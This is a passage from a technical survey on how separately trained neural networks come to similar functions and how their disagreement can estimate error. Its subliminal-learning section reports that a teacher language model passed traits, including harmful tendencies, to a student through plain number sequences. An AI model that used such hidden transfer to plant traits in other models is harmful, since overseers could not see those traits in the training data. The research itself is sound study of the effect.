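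Real networks also change their hidden features during training, whereas in the limit each hidden unit's activation changes by a vanishing amount. When Bansal and colleagues used untrained networks as front models in stitching, performance was poor at late cuts, which suggests that training changes the activations in late layers considerably. The limit shows that different random weights can lead to nearly the same function, but it doesn't describe how networks of ordinary size reach similar functions.

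### Copying a teacher

Distillation trains a student network on a teacher network's outputs. It is a useful test because the target is a function that a network has already learned. If the student and teacher have the same architecture, a perfect copy exists, since the student could have the same weights as the teacher.

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found that students often match their teachers surprisingly poorly. One possible explanation is that the student has too few examples of the teacher's behaviour. To test this, they added artificial pictures to the training data of a student that learned CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, from a teacher with the same architecture. The student then agreed with the teacher more often, but its accuracy on test pictures fell. A student that copies an imperfect teacher more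 closely also copies more of its errors.

More examples did not remove the mismatch between students and teachers, and students could fail to match their teachers even on the data used for distillation. Stanton and colleagues therefore identify optimisation as a key cause. A student that started close enough to the teacher's final weights recovered the teacher's function, but one that started from an ordinary random initialisation learned a different function.

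This result shows the limits of the other explanations. Similar stages of training and a bias towards simple functions may bring separate runs close together, but a network's starting point still matters, and even explicitly training it to copy another network doesn't reliably remove the remaining differences.

### When teacher and student share a starting point

A student model that shares a starting point with its teacher can also acquire the teacher's traits when the training examples don't appear to contain them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. After this training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

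Harmful tendencies also passed through number sequences. The effect generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers contained no message about owls that models in general could learn. The effect also occurred in a small digit classifier. A student that never saw a digit or a class label learned to recognise more than half of the test digits by imitating its teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. This worked only if student and teacher had started from the same weights.

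Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains how this can happen. Let both networks start with weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher take one small step $\varepsilon\Delta$ in the direction that reduces its own loss, $\Delta = -\nabla L(\theta_0)$. If $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs for some input $x$ with respect to the weights, this step changes the teacher's outputs by about $\varepsilon J\Delta$. A student that takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce its squared distance from those outputs changes its weights by

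$$\delta = \eta\varepsilon J^\top J\Delta.$$

The inner product of the two directions is

$$\Delta^\top\delta = \eta\varepsilon\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \geq 0.$$

To first order, the student's step therefore never increases the teacher's loss and usually reduces it. The input $x$ can be anything, even noise, because the proof doesn't depend on how $x$ relates to the teacher's task. If the student starts from different weights, its derivatives differ from the teacher's, and imitating the teacher on $x$ can move it in an unrelated or even opposite direction.

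The theorem covers a single small training step on the teacher's full outputs. Language models train for many steps on sampled text, so the theorem makes the effect plausible but doesn't predict its size.

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, reproduced the effect and traced it mostly to a small number of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have written different things. When they excluded these tokens from training, most of the transfer disappeared. Training a single early layer was enough to produce the effect, but small changes such as rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

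## Using agreement between networks to estimate their error

Separate training runs reach similar functions but still disagree on some inputs. On ordinary test data, the share of inputs on which two runs disagree is often close to the share each run gets wrong. The ten CIFAR-10 runs described earlier had an error rate of 6% and disagreed on 5.7% of the pictures. If the match were reliable, one could estimate a network's error without labeled test data by training it a second time and comparing the two runs.

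The limits given earlier allow two networks with the same error rate $e$ to disagree on any share of inputs from 0 to $2e$, so their disagreement need not match their error rate. With two classes, disagreement equals $e$ only if the networks share exactly half of their errors. Konda's elliptic-curve transformers come close, sharing about 55%. The match fails on ImageNet, where separately trained copies of a 50-layer network disagreed on 15% of the pictures, although such networks get about 24% wrong.

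### From separate training data to the same data

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, first proposed as a general rule that two classifiers trained on separate data agree on test inputs about as often as each is correct. They drew two non-overlapping subsets from a training set and trained the same kind of classifier on each until it fitted its subset perfectly. The rule held for residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and approximately for kernel methods and for decision trees on 92 small datasets, even when accuracy was poor.

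They regard the rule as part of a broader pattern, in which a classifier that fits its training data perfectly gives answers on new inputs that are distributed like the training labels, including their errors. In one experiment, they labelled 30% of the cats in the training data as objects, then trained a network to tell animals from objects. The network called roughly 30% of new cats objects and made few such errors on other animals. If networks' answers are distributed like the labels, one can estimate a network's accuracy by comparing its answers with a second network's instead of with the labels.

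Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that the rate at which two runs disagree still nearly matches their test error when both use the same training data. They trained pairs of 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and varied the width, step size, batch size and other settings from pair to pair. The runs in a pair differed in their starting weights, the order of the data, the training data, or a combination of these. The table gives averages over 100 networks trained on 10,000 pictures.

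| What differed between runs | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 disagreement | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| Data order only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 67.9% | 58.8% |

Disagreement between two networks slightly overestimated their error when they were trained on separate data, but underestimated it when they were trained on the same data, by about 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100. Disagreement also matched error less closely for fully connected networks trained on all of MNIST, but the close match returned when the training set was reduced to 2,000 digits.

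Disagreement also tracked small differences in error between training settings. For runs that differed only in data order, it accounted for 94% of the variation in CIFAR-10 error across all settings. Part of this came from whether training used data augmentation, which randomly alters the images. When networks trained with and without augmentation were considered separately, disagreement accounted for about 73% of the variation within each group.

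A single pair of runs gives a usable but rough estimate. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the estimate from one pair was off by 11% of the error rate on average, so a true error of 10% might be estimated as about 9% or 11%. Averaging the estimates from four pairs reduced the discrepancy to about 3% of the error rate.

### Deriving the equality

Imagine training the same network very many times, and let $p_k$ be the share of runs that choose class $k$ for a given input. Two independent runs both choose $k$ with probability $p_k^2$, so

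$$\text{expected disagreement} = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2.$$

Next, collect all inputs with the same frequencies $p_1, \dots, p_C$, and let $q_k$ be the share of them whose correct label is $k$. A run is right on these inputs with probability $\sum_k p_k q_k$, so

$$\text{expected error} = 1 - \sum_k p_k q_k.$$

If the labels follow the same frequencies as the runs, $q_k = p_k$ and the two quantities are equal.

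Suppose that, for each of 100 pictures, 70% of training runs produce the label "cat" and 30% produce "dog". Two randomly chosen runs disagree on a picture with probability $2 \cdot 0.7 \cdot 0.3 = 0.42$. If 70 of the pictures show cats and 30 show dogs, the average error rate is 30% on the cats and 70% on the dogs, so the overall error is $0.7 \cdot 0.3 + 0.3 \cdot 0.7 = 0.42$, which equals the disagreement. If 90 of the pictures show cats and 10 show dogs, the disagreement is still 0.42 but the error is 0.34.

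Error and disagreement are equal when averaged over the group, but not on each picture. The error is 0.3 on any single cat and 0.7 on any single dog, while the disagreement is 0.42 on both. Nakkiran and Bansal considered a simpler explanation, in which every run is right on "easy" inputs and picks a class at random on "hard" ones. Error and disagreement would then match on every input, but the researchers found that the two often differ on single inputs and match only on average.

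Jiang and colleagues state the condition for this balance as a form of calibration. For every class $k$ and every frequency $s$, among the inputs for which a share $s$ of the runs choose $k$, a share $s$ must really belong to $k$:

$$P\big(Y = k \mid p_k(X) = s\big) = s.$$

A weaker version, which adds up both sides over the classes, is enough:

$$\sum_k P\big(Y = k,\; p_k(X) = s\big) = s\sum_k P\big(p_k(X) = s\big).$$

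Both conditions concern the whole collection of runs and depend only on which class each network predicts. A single network can therefore be badly calibrated without violating either condition, for instance by giving a probability of 0.99 to answers that are right 80% of the time.

When the condition fails, subtracting the two formulas shows the direction of the mistake:

$$\text{error} - \text{disagreement} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k p_k\,(p_k - q_k)\Big].$$

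The difference is positive when runs agree with each other more often than with the labels, as they do in the table when both runs use the same data.

Calibration is sufficient but not necessary for expected disagreement to equal expected error. Jiang and colleagues give an example with two classes, in which 10% of runs choose the first class on each input in one half of the data and 20% choose it on each input in the other half. Expected disagreement is 0.25. If the first class is correct for 10% of the inputs in the first half and 20% in the second, the collection is calibrated and the error is also 0.25. The error is still 0.25 if the first class is correct for 25% and 0% instead, because the two deviations from calibration change the error by equal and opposite amounts.

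### The charge of circularity

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this reasoning is circular. Using disagreement to estimate error requires knowing that the runs are calibrated on the data in question. Checking this takes labels, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary and which could be used to measure the error directly.

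They also show that the theorem is weaker than it seems. The quantity $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$ is the error that the collection of runs would have if the frequencies of its answers were the correct probabilities. The same proof works for a single network if two answers drawn at random from its soft predictions replace the two runs. So the theorem amounts to saying that a model can predict its own error if it estimates its own reliability correctly.

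To test whether calibration can be assumed, Kirsch and Gal trained 25 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. They started with the pictures on which the networks disagreed least and gradually added those with more disagreement. Calibration worsened as they did so on both datasets, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The assumption is therefore less reliable where disagreement is high, which is where an estimate of error matters most.

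Because of this objection, the theorem can't be used as a guarantee, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem. The objection is weaker against the observation itself. In Kirsch and Gal's own experiment, the gap between error and disagreement levelled off as calibration worsened, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. Calibration error sets only a loose upper limit on the gap. For the CIFAR-10 runs that differed in starting weights, Jiang and colleagues put the limit at about 10 percentage points, but the actual gap was 3.

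The match between disagreement and test error has held on several datasets where the test data came from the same source as the training data, which is a reason to expect it on similar datasets. On such datasets, however, a few hundred held-out labels would be enough to estimate the error directly, so disagreement is useful mainly when labels are so scarce that all of them are needed for training.

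Disagreement estimates error against labels that have the same faults as the training labels, a limitation that neither paper stresses. In the example of the mislabelled cats, suppose that 30% of runs, each trained on fresh data with the same fault, call any given cat an object. Nakkiran and Bansal report preliminary evidence for such behaviour. Two runs then disagree on 42% of cats, which equals their error against equally faulty labels, but their error on cats against correct labels is 30%. If *every* cat in the training data were labelled "object", the runs would agree on nearly all cats and misclassify them.

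### What the equality explains about generalisation

The equality between error and disagreement holds even for networks that have learned nothing, so it does not explain why either quantity is small. Networks that pick one of ten equally common classes at random have 90% error and disagree with each other on 90% of inputs. They are also perfectly calibrated as a collection, because 10% of the networks predict each class and each class is correct 10% of the time.

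A full explanation of good performance on new data would have to show why most runs choose the right class for most inputs. The biases in the previous section may explain this. The equality raises a separate question, which Jiang and colleagues do not claim to answer, about why the frequencies of the runs' predictions should match those of the labels.

Networks from different training runs on CIFAR-10 disagree nearly as often as they err, which rules out some simple accounts of training. In the infinite-width limit with a starting output of zero, for example, runs would never disagree, whatever their error. A theory of why runs are similar therefore also has to explain why they disagree as often as they do.

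### When the data change

Estimating error without labels would be most useful when a network receives out-of-distribution inputs. Nakkiran and Bansal warned that their rule works less well on such inputs. Jiang and colleagues tested it on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They trained 50-layer networks on one style and tested them on the others. The table shows some of their results for networks pretrained on ImageNet.

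| Trained on | Tested on | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoons | Paintings | 25.6% | 25.3% |
| Paintings | Sketches | 38.7% | 36.4% |
| Sketches | Paintings | 51.9% | 41.4% |
| Sketches | Photographs | 52.0% | 29.1% |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% |
| Photographs | Sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% |

The results in the first two rows are surprisingly good, since the networks in each pair started from the same ImageNet weights except in the final layer. Such fine-tuned pairs often satisfied the equality better than networks trained from scratch, though their shared starting weights would be expected to make them agree too much.

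In the last two rows, disagreement would put the error at 25% or less, when it is about 70%. Disagreement was lower than error in 11 of the 12 combinations of different styles, so it usually makes networks look more accurate than they are. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) cites further evidence that agreement can rise under a shift while the predictions are consistently wrong. Its method, FRAP, adds the predictions of a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data) and generally estimated performance better than earlier methods.

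### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, replace the equality with a weaker assumption. Earlier research had found that when many networks move from familiar to shifted data, their new accuracies often lie on a line when plotted against their old ones:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) + b.$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function, which turns a probability into the matching point on a standard normal distribution (0.5 becomes 0 and 0.95 becomes 1.64). Finding $a$ and $b$ this way requires labels for the shifted data. Baek and colleagues found that the *agreement* between pairs of networks often lies on nearly the same line, and measuring agreement doesn't require labels.

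They compared hundreds of networks on more than 20 shifts. When accuracy closely followed a line, so did agreement, with almost the same slope and intercept. When accuracy did not, agreement didn't either. Agreement can therefore serve as a check on whether the method applies. The basic method has three steps:

1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on the old data and on the new data.
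2. Fit a line to these pairs of values after the probit transformation.
3. Put each network's old accuracy into the equation of the line to estimate its new accuracy.

For CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog, the agreement line has slope 0.870 and intercept −0.239. A network with 95% accuracy on ordinary pictures should therefore get $\Phi(0.870 \cdot 1.645 - 0.239) \approx 88.3\%$ of the foggy ones right. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%. On CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of the dataset, the slopes of the two lines differ more. For the same network, the agreement line gives 87.6% and the accuracy line gives 83.6%.

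A refined version, ALine-D, also uses the agreement of each particular pair. If $A_f$ and $A_g$ are the probit-transformed accuracies of two networks, $G$ is their transformed agreement and a prime marks the new data, then

$$\frac{A'_f + A'_g}{2} = G' + a\left(\frac{A_f + A_g}{2} - G\right).$$

Every pair gives one such equation, and with three or more networks we can solve for the unknown accuracies by least squares. The next table compares this method's average error, in percentage points, with that of two alternatives. Plain agreement uses the agreement rate as the estimate of accuracy. ATC chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of predictions below it on the old data equals the error rate there, then uses the share of new predictions below that threshold as the estimate of the new error rate.

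| New data | ALine-D | ATC | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.45 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected ImageNet pictures) | 2.06 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| Satellite images | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| Tissue samples from another hospital | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

In the last two rows, neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line closely. Baek and colleagues write that ALine-D still beats the other methods there, but on the wildlife pictures, averaging each network's confidence did slightly better, with an error of 4.46 points.

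The method doesn't require the networks to be calibrated or to share an architecture. It even worked with snapshots from a single training run, so users don't have to train a collection of networks. With those snapshots, its estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on a new version of CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

### Why agreement need not follow the accuracy line

In a simple model with linear classifiers, accuracy always follows a line but agreement usually does not. The inputs of two equally common classes are normally distributed around opposite means, with the same spread in every direction. Each classifier computes a weighted sum of the inputs and picks a class by its sign. If the average sum for a class lies $m$ standard deviations from zero, accuracy is $\Phi(m)$. A shift that halves the distance between the two means also halves $m$ for every classifier. All accuracies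 then lie on a line with $a = \tfrac12$ and $b = 0$, so an accuracy of 95% falls to 79.5%.

Agreement also depends on how strongly the noise in the two classifiers' sums is correlated, and the shift leaves this correlation unchanged. For two classifiers that both start at 95% accuracy, the model gives:

| Correlation of the noise | Agreement before | Agreement after | Value on the accuracy line |
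|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 67.4% | 74.4% |
| 0.5 | 92.4% | 77.0% | 76.3% |
| 0.8 | 95.0% | 85.6% | 79.4% |

Agreement lies close to the accuracy line only for a correlation near 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8, disagreement and error are both 5% before the shift, but afterwards disagreement is 14% and error is 20.5%. This resembles the PACS results, where error usually grew more than disagreement.

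The model is consistent with another finding by Baek and colleagues. The accuracies of linear classifiers, random forests and other older methods also fell on a line, but their agreement fell on a different line. The accuracy and agreement lines matched only for neural networks, so the match depends on how the networks' errors are correlated. The match remains an empirical regularity, and a new distribution shift could break it without any sign in the unlabelled data.

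### Bounding the error with a hostile critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, look for an upper limit on the error instead of a best guess. They found that earlier methods usually overestimate accuracy, and by more when the true accuracy is lower. Their method trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the network $f$ on the old data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new data, rather than relying on the disagreement between two ordinary runs.

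Let $d_{\text{old}}(f,g)$ and $d_{\text{new}}(f,g)$ be the disagreement of $f$ and $g$ on the two kinds of data. The disagreement discrepancy is

$$\Delta(f, g) = d_{\text{new}}(f, g) - d_{\text{old}}(f, g).$$

If $y$ is the correct labelling, the error of $f$ is its disagreement with $y$, so its new error is exactly its old error plus $\Delta(f, y)$. Without new labels, $\Delta(f, y)$ is unknown. But nobody chose the correct labelling to make $f$ look bad, whereas the critic $g$ has exactly that purpose. If $\Delta(f, y) \leq \Delta(f, g)$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

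$$\text{new error} \leq \text{old error} + \Delta(f, g) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_{\text{old}} + 4n_{\text{new}})\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{old}}\,n_{\text{new}}}},$$

where the first two terms on the right come from samples of $n_{\text{old}}$ and $n_{\text{new}}$ inputs. Suppose that $f$ has 5% error on the old data, and that the critic disagrees with it on 2% of the old inputs and 30% of the new ones. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and $\delta = 0.05$, the new error is at most $0.05 + 0.28 + 0.027$, or about 36%.

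An unrestricted critic could disagree with $f$ on every new input, which would make the limit useless. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore restrict the critic to linear classifiers on the network's late activations or its class scores. In their tests on image datasets, the limit held in nearly every case, including under shifts that lowered accuracy by as much as 70 percentage points. On average, it estimated accuracy about as well as competing methods.

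The assumption about the critic is equivalent to the limit itself, apart from sampling error, so it is no easier to verify without labels than calibration is. Its advantage is that one can sometimes predict where it will fail. For example, a digit classifier may have learned to rely on background colour, so that its late activations encode nothing else. If the new pictures have the same colours but the digits no longer match them, the classifier will get about 90% wrong. A critic that receives only those activations can't behave differently on the new pictures, so $\Delta(f, g)$ is near zero and the limit is close to the old error. Two networks that rely on colour would also keep agreeing with each other, so neither plain disagreement nor agreement-on-the-line would reveal the problem.

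*ODD* (2025) tries to improve the critic. There is little reason for a critic to disagree with the network on new inputs that resemble the old ones, so the method discourages disagreement there and concentrates it on inputs that the old data do not cover. On 100 artificial datasets with two features and varying overlap between old and new data, this gave tighter limits on the error than the original method.

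A count of differing answers gives gradient descent no direction to follow, so the critic is trained on a smooth substitute for disagreement. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that a poor substitute can miss the critic that disagrees most. The computed limit on the error is then too low, and the true error can exceed it.

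## Networks that agree but work differently

Two networks can produce the same answers by different procedures. This happens in trained networks as well as in constructed examples, yet researchers often take agreement as evidence that both networks work in the same way.

### From shared errors to a shared strategy

Correct answers reveal little about a network's method, because any good method produces them. Geirhos and colleagues therefore compare networks by their errors. A network that classifies by texture should fail on different pictures from one that classifies by shape, so two networks that fail on the same pictures far more often than chance predicts probably use similar strategies. Geirhos and colleagues found high error consistency among 16 convolutional networks and infer that all of them seem to use fairly similar strategies.

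Similar errors are necessary for similar strategies but not sufficient. Quicksort and Mergesort, for example, sort in different ways but always return the same list. Shared strategies are therefore only a likely explanation for shared errors. The strength of this inference depends on whether networks with different strategies would have failed on different inputs in the same test. If blurred or mislabelled pictures cause every strategy to fail, shared errors on those pictures can't distinguish between strategies.

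Two systems can share a strategy without making similar errors. If two people follow the same perfect rule but each has random lapses on 10% of the pictures, their errors are independent and their error consistency is 0. Such lapses may be one reason why people had lower error consistency with each other than the networks did.

### A hundred runs of one language model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested whether training runs that agree on ordinary data also generalise in the same way. They trained BERT 100 times on the MNLI dataset to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

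On 9,815 other sentence pairs from MNLI, every run was between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 pairs and all were wrong on 526. On average, two runs gave the same answer on 93.1% of the sentence pairs. If their errors had been independent, they would both have been right or both wrong on only about 73%, so their error consistency was at least 0.74. That is higher than for most of the networks discussed above, and by the argument from shared errors it suggests that the runs share a single strategy.

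McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This gives the wrong answer for "The nurse called the pilot" and "The pilot called the nurse". The table shows accuracy on five types of pair for which this shortcut fails. Guessing would give 50%.

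| What makes the shortcut fail | Lowest run | Highest run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The better runs must have used some information about sentence structure, because a general tendency to answer "implies" less often can't explain their scores. When the words overlapped and the first sentence did imply the second, every run was right at least 93% of the time.

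Differences between runs can also come from the particular examples in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) examines 1,000 runs each of two sizes of BERT on a task of recognising paraphrases. For the smaller size, accuracy had a standard deviation between runs of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 on the wider distribution that the test set represents. For the larger size, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation reflected real differences between runs. Chance also poorly explains the spread on swapped subjects and objects, which had a standard deviation of 17 points, because independent errors on as few as 100 pairs would produce only about 4.

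*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), a follow-up on the same 100 runs, describes the more successful runs as using syntax and the others as using something close to a "bag of words", which ignores word order. It cites Juneja and colleagues, who found that the two groups lie in separate basins, which are regions of low error in the space of weights with higher error between them. But even the more successful runs had learned only part of English syntax, since none got more than 4% of the passives right.

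### Underspecified training

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. This is a problem when the networks behave differently on other data, because the usual test can't tell them apart.

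D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from failures caused by training data that reward a shortcut, which should be the same in every run. The HANS results fit both descriptions. All runs failed on passives, but only some failed badly on swapped subjects and objects.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They tested each one on ordinary pictures, on heavily distorted versions of the same pictures, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

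| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

Independent errors on 50,000 pixelated pictures would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points, so some runs really are better than others at recognising such pictures. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did little to predict which runs these were.

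D'Amour and colleagues also point to disagreement, which rose from 16.0% on ImageNet to 50.9% on ObjectNet. This is weaker evidence, because the error rate rose too, from 24.1% to 74.1%. The ratio of disagreement to error rose only from 0.66 to 0.69.

Using a larger network and much more pretraining data, as in BiT, raised accuracy but did not remove the differences between runs. BiT's 30 runs averaged 86.2% on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 46.2% on pictures with changed contrast, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

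Medical classifiers gave mixed results. Ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease differed only in the random initialisation before their final stage of training, but their accuracy varied more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. Two networks were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar types of camera but clearly differed on the unfamiliar one. In a similar test of skin classifiers across four skin types, the variation exceeded sampling noise for only one type ($p = 0.03$). Four independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 11% of the time.

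These networks are old, so they don't show how much random seeds matter in the language models of 2026. Konda's 50 elliptic-curve transformers are recent and agreed on nearly all test curves, but only one had its internals analyzed in detail.

### Equal accuracy, different answers for the same person

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) studies what happens to individuals when several models are about equally accurate. A prediction problem has predictive multiplicity if such models give conflicting answers for the same case.

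XOR again provides a small example. Suppose 25 data points lie at each of its four corners. A linear classifier can be right on at most three corners, and there are four ways to do this, each wrong at a different corner. All four classifiers are 75% accurate, but any two disagree on half of the data.

Ambiguity and discrepancy appeared earlier as measures for a fixed group of networks. Marx and colleagues instead consider *every* model of a given type whose error rate is at most $\epsilon$ above that of a baseline $h_0$. If $S_\epsilon$ is this set and there are $n$ cases, then

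$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h \in S_\epsilon}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)], \qquad \text{discrepancy} = \max_{h \in S_\epsilon}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)].$$

Ambiguity allows a different competing model for each case, while discrepancy requires one model to produce all the changes.

Marx and colleagues computed discrepancy and ambiguity for linear classifiers that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, using the COMPAS data published by the news organisation ProPublica. The baseline classifier had an error rate of 32.7%. Among classifiers with an error rate at most one percentage point higher, discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity was 44%. For predictions of violent crime, the choice of model could change the prediction for 72.9% of the African Americans and 37.2% of the white people in the data.

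The models also reach their answers differently. In the baseline, being 25 or younger adds only 0.5 to a person's score, while having at least five prior offences adds 16.6. In the competing model whose answers differ most from the baseline's, the two factors add nearly equal amounts, 7.7 and 7.8.

Training many models does not reliably reveal this variety. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 classifiers with different settings, they found a discrepancy of only 7% and an ambiguity of 10%. Their exact method searches directly for conflicting models, but they developed it for linear classifiers, and neural networks are much harder to search.

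*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows that models with the same yes-or-no predictions can still give the same person conflicting risk estimates.

### Two ways to add on a clock

In the examples so far, networks with different strategies eventually gave different answers. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes networks that give the same correct answers by different procedures. The task is modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock. The networks added numbers modulo 59, but the hours of a clock are enough to explain both procedures.

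To compute $10 + 5$ modulo 12, which is 3, both procedures start by placing each number $n$ on a circle at the angle $\theta_n = 30° \cdot n$. The number 10 is at 300°, or the point $(0.5, -0.866)$, and 5 is at 150°, or $(-0.866, 0.5)$.

The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, which it does by multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b, \qquad \sin(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

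For 10 and 5, this gives the point $(0, 1)$, which lies at 90°, the position of 3.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers, here $(-0.183, -0.183)$. For every pair that adds up to 3, the midpoint lies on the same line through the centre of the circle. Each possible answer has its own line, and the area closest to it consists of two opposite slices, like those of a pizza. To find the right line, the network can compute two numbers from the midpoint $(x, y)$:

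$$\alpha = |x| - |y|, \qquad \beta = \frac{|x + y| - |x - y|}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The result for 10 and 5 is $(0, 0.26)$, which again points to 90°. This step needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute because $|t| = \max(0, t) + \max(0, -t)$. The Clock algorithm needs multiplication, which a transformer can perform with attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions in the input.

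Both procedures then score each possible answer $c$ by how well the computed point aligns with the direction of $c$. These are the scores for the correct answer:

| Sum modulo 12 | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| $1 + 2 = 3$ | 1 | 0.97 |
| $10 + 5 = 3$ | 1 | 0.26 |
| $10 + 4 = 2$ | 1 | 0 |

Pizza fails on the last sum because 10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, but nearly opposite numbers cause similar trouble. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers far apart on one circle can be close together on another.

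Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was fixed. Three tests showed that the first used Clock and the second used Pizza:

- **Sensitivity to the two inputs.** Pizza uses only the midpoint, so a small shift in either number's position has the same effect on the score. In Clock, the effect of shifting one number depends on the position of the other. The average cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.99 in the network with fixed attention and 0.33 in the standard one.
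- **Dependence on distance.** In Pizza, the score of the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the scores still varied among sums with the same distance, relative to their variation overall. The result was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the standard one.
- **Keeping only some circles.** Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the network with fixed attention and compared its scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%. With three circles, this network got 91.4% of the sums right, while the standard network got all of them right.

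The second test uses the networks' outputs, so the two networks are functionally identical only in their hard predictions. Their scores differ in a way that reflects the procedure, and comparing only the chosen answers would miss this difference.

The two networks also have different architectures. When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, they found a fairly sharp change from Pizza to Clock, at a higher strength in wider networks. Many networks used neither procedure in its usual form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the other procedures for later study.

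Whether Clock and Pizza are different also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. Each group of units responds to numbers at roughly regular intervals, and several groups with different intervals together identify the answer. Two networks can therefore share this plan but implement it with different operations.

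### Several explanations of one network

To compare the mechanisms of two networks, researchers must first identify the mechanism of each. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) show in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that many incompatible explanations of a single network can meet common standards for identifying its mechanism.

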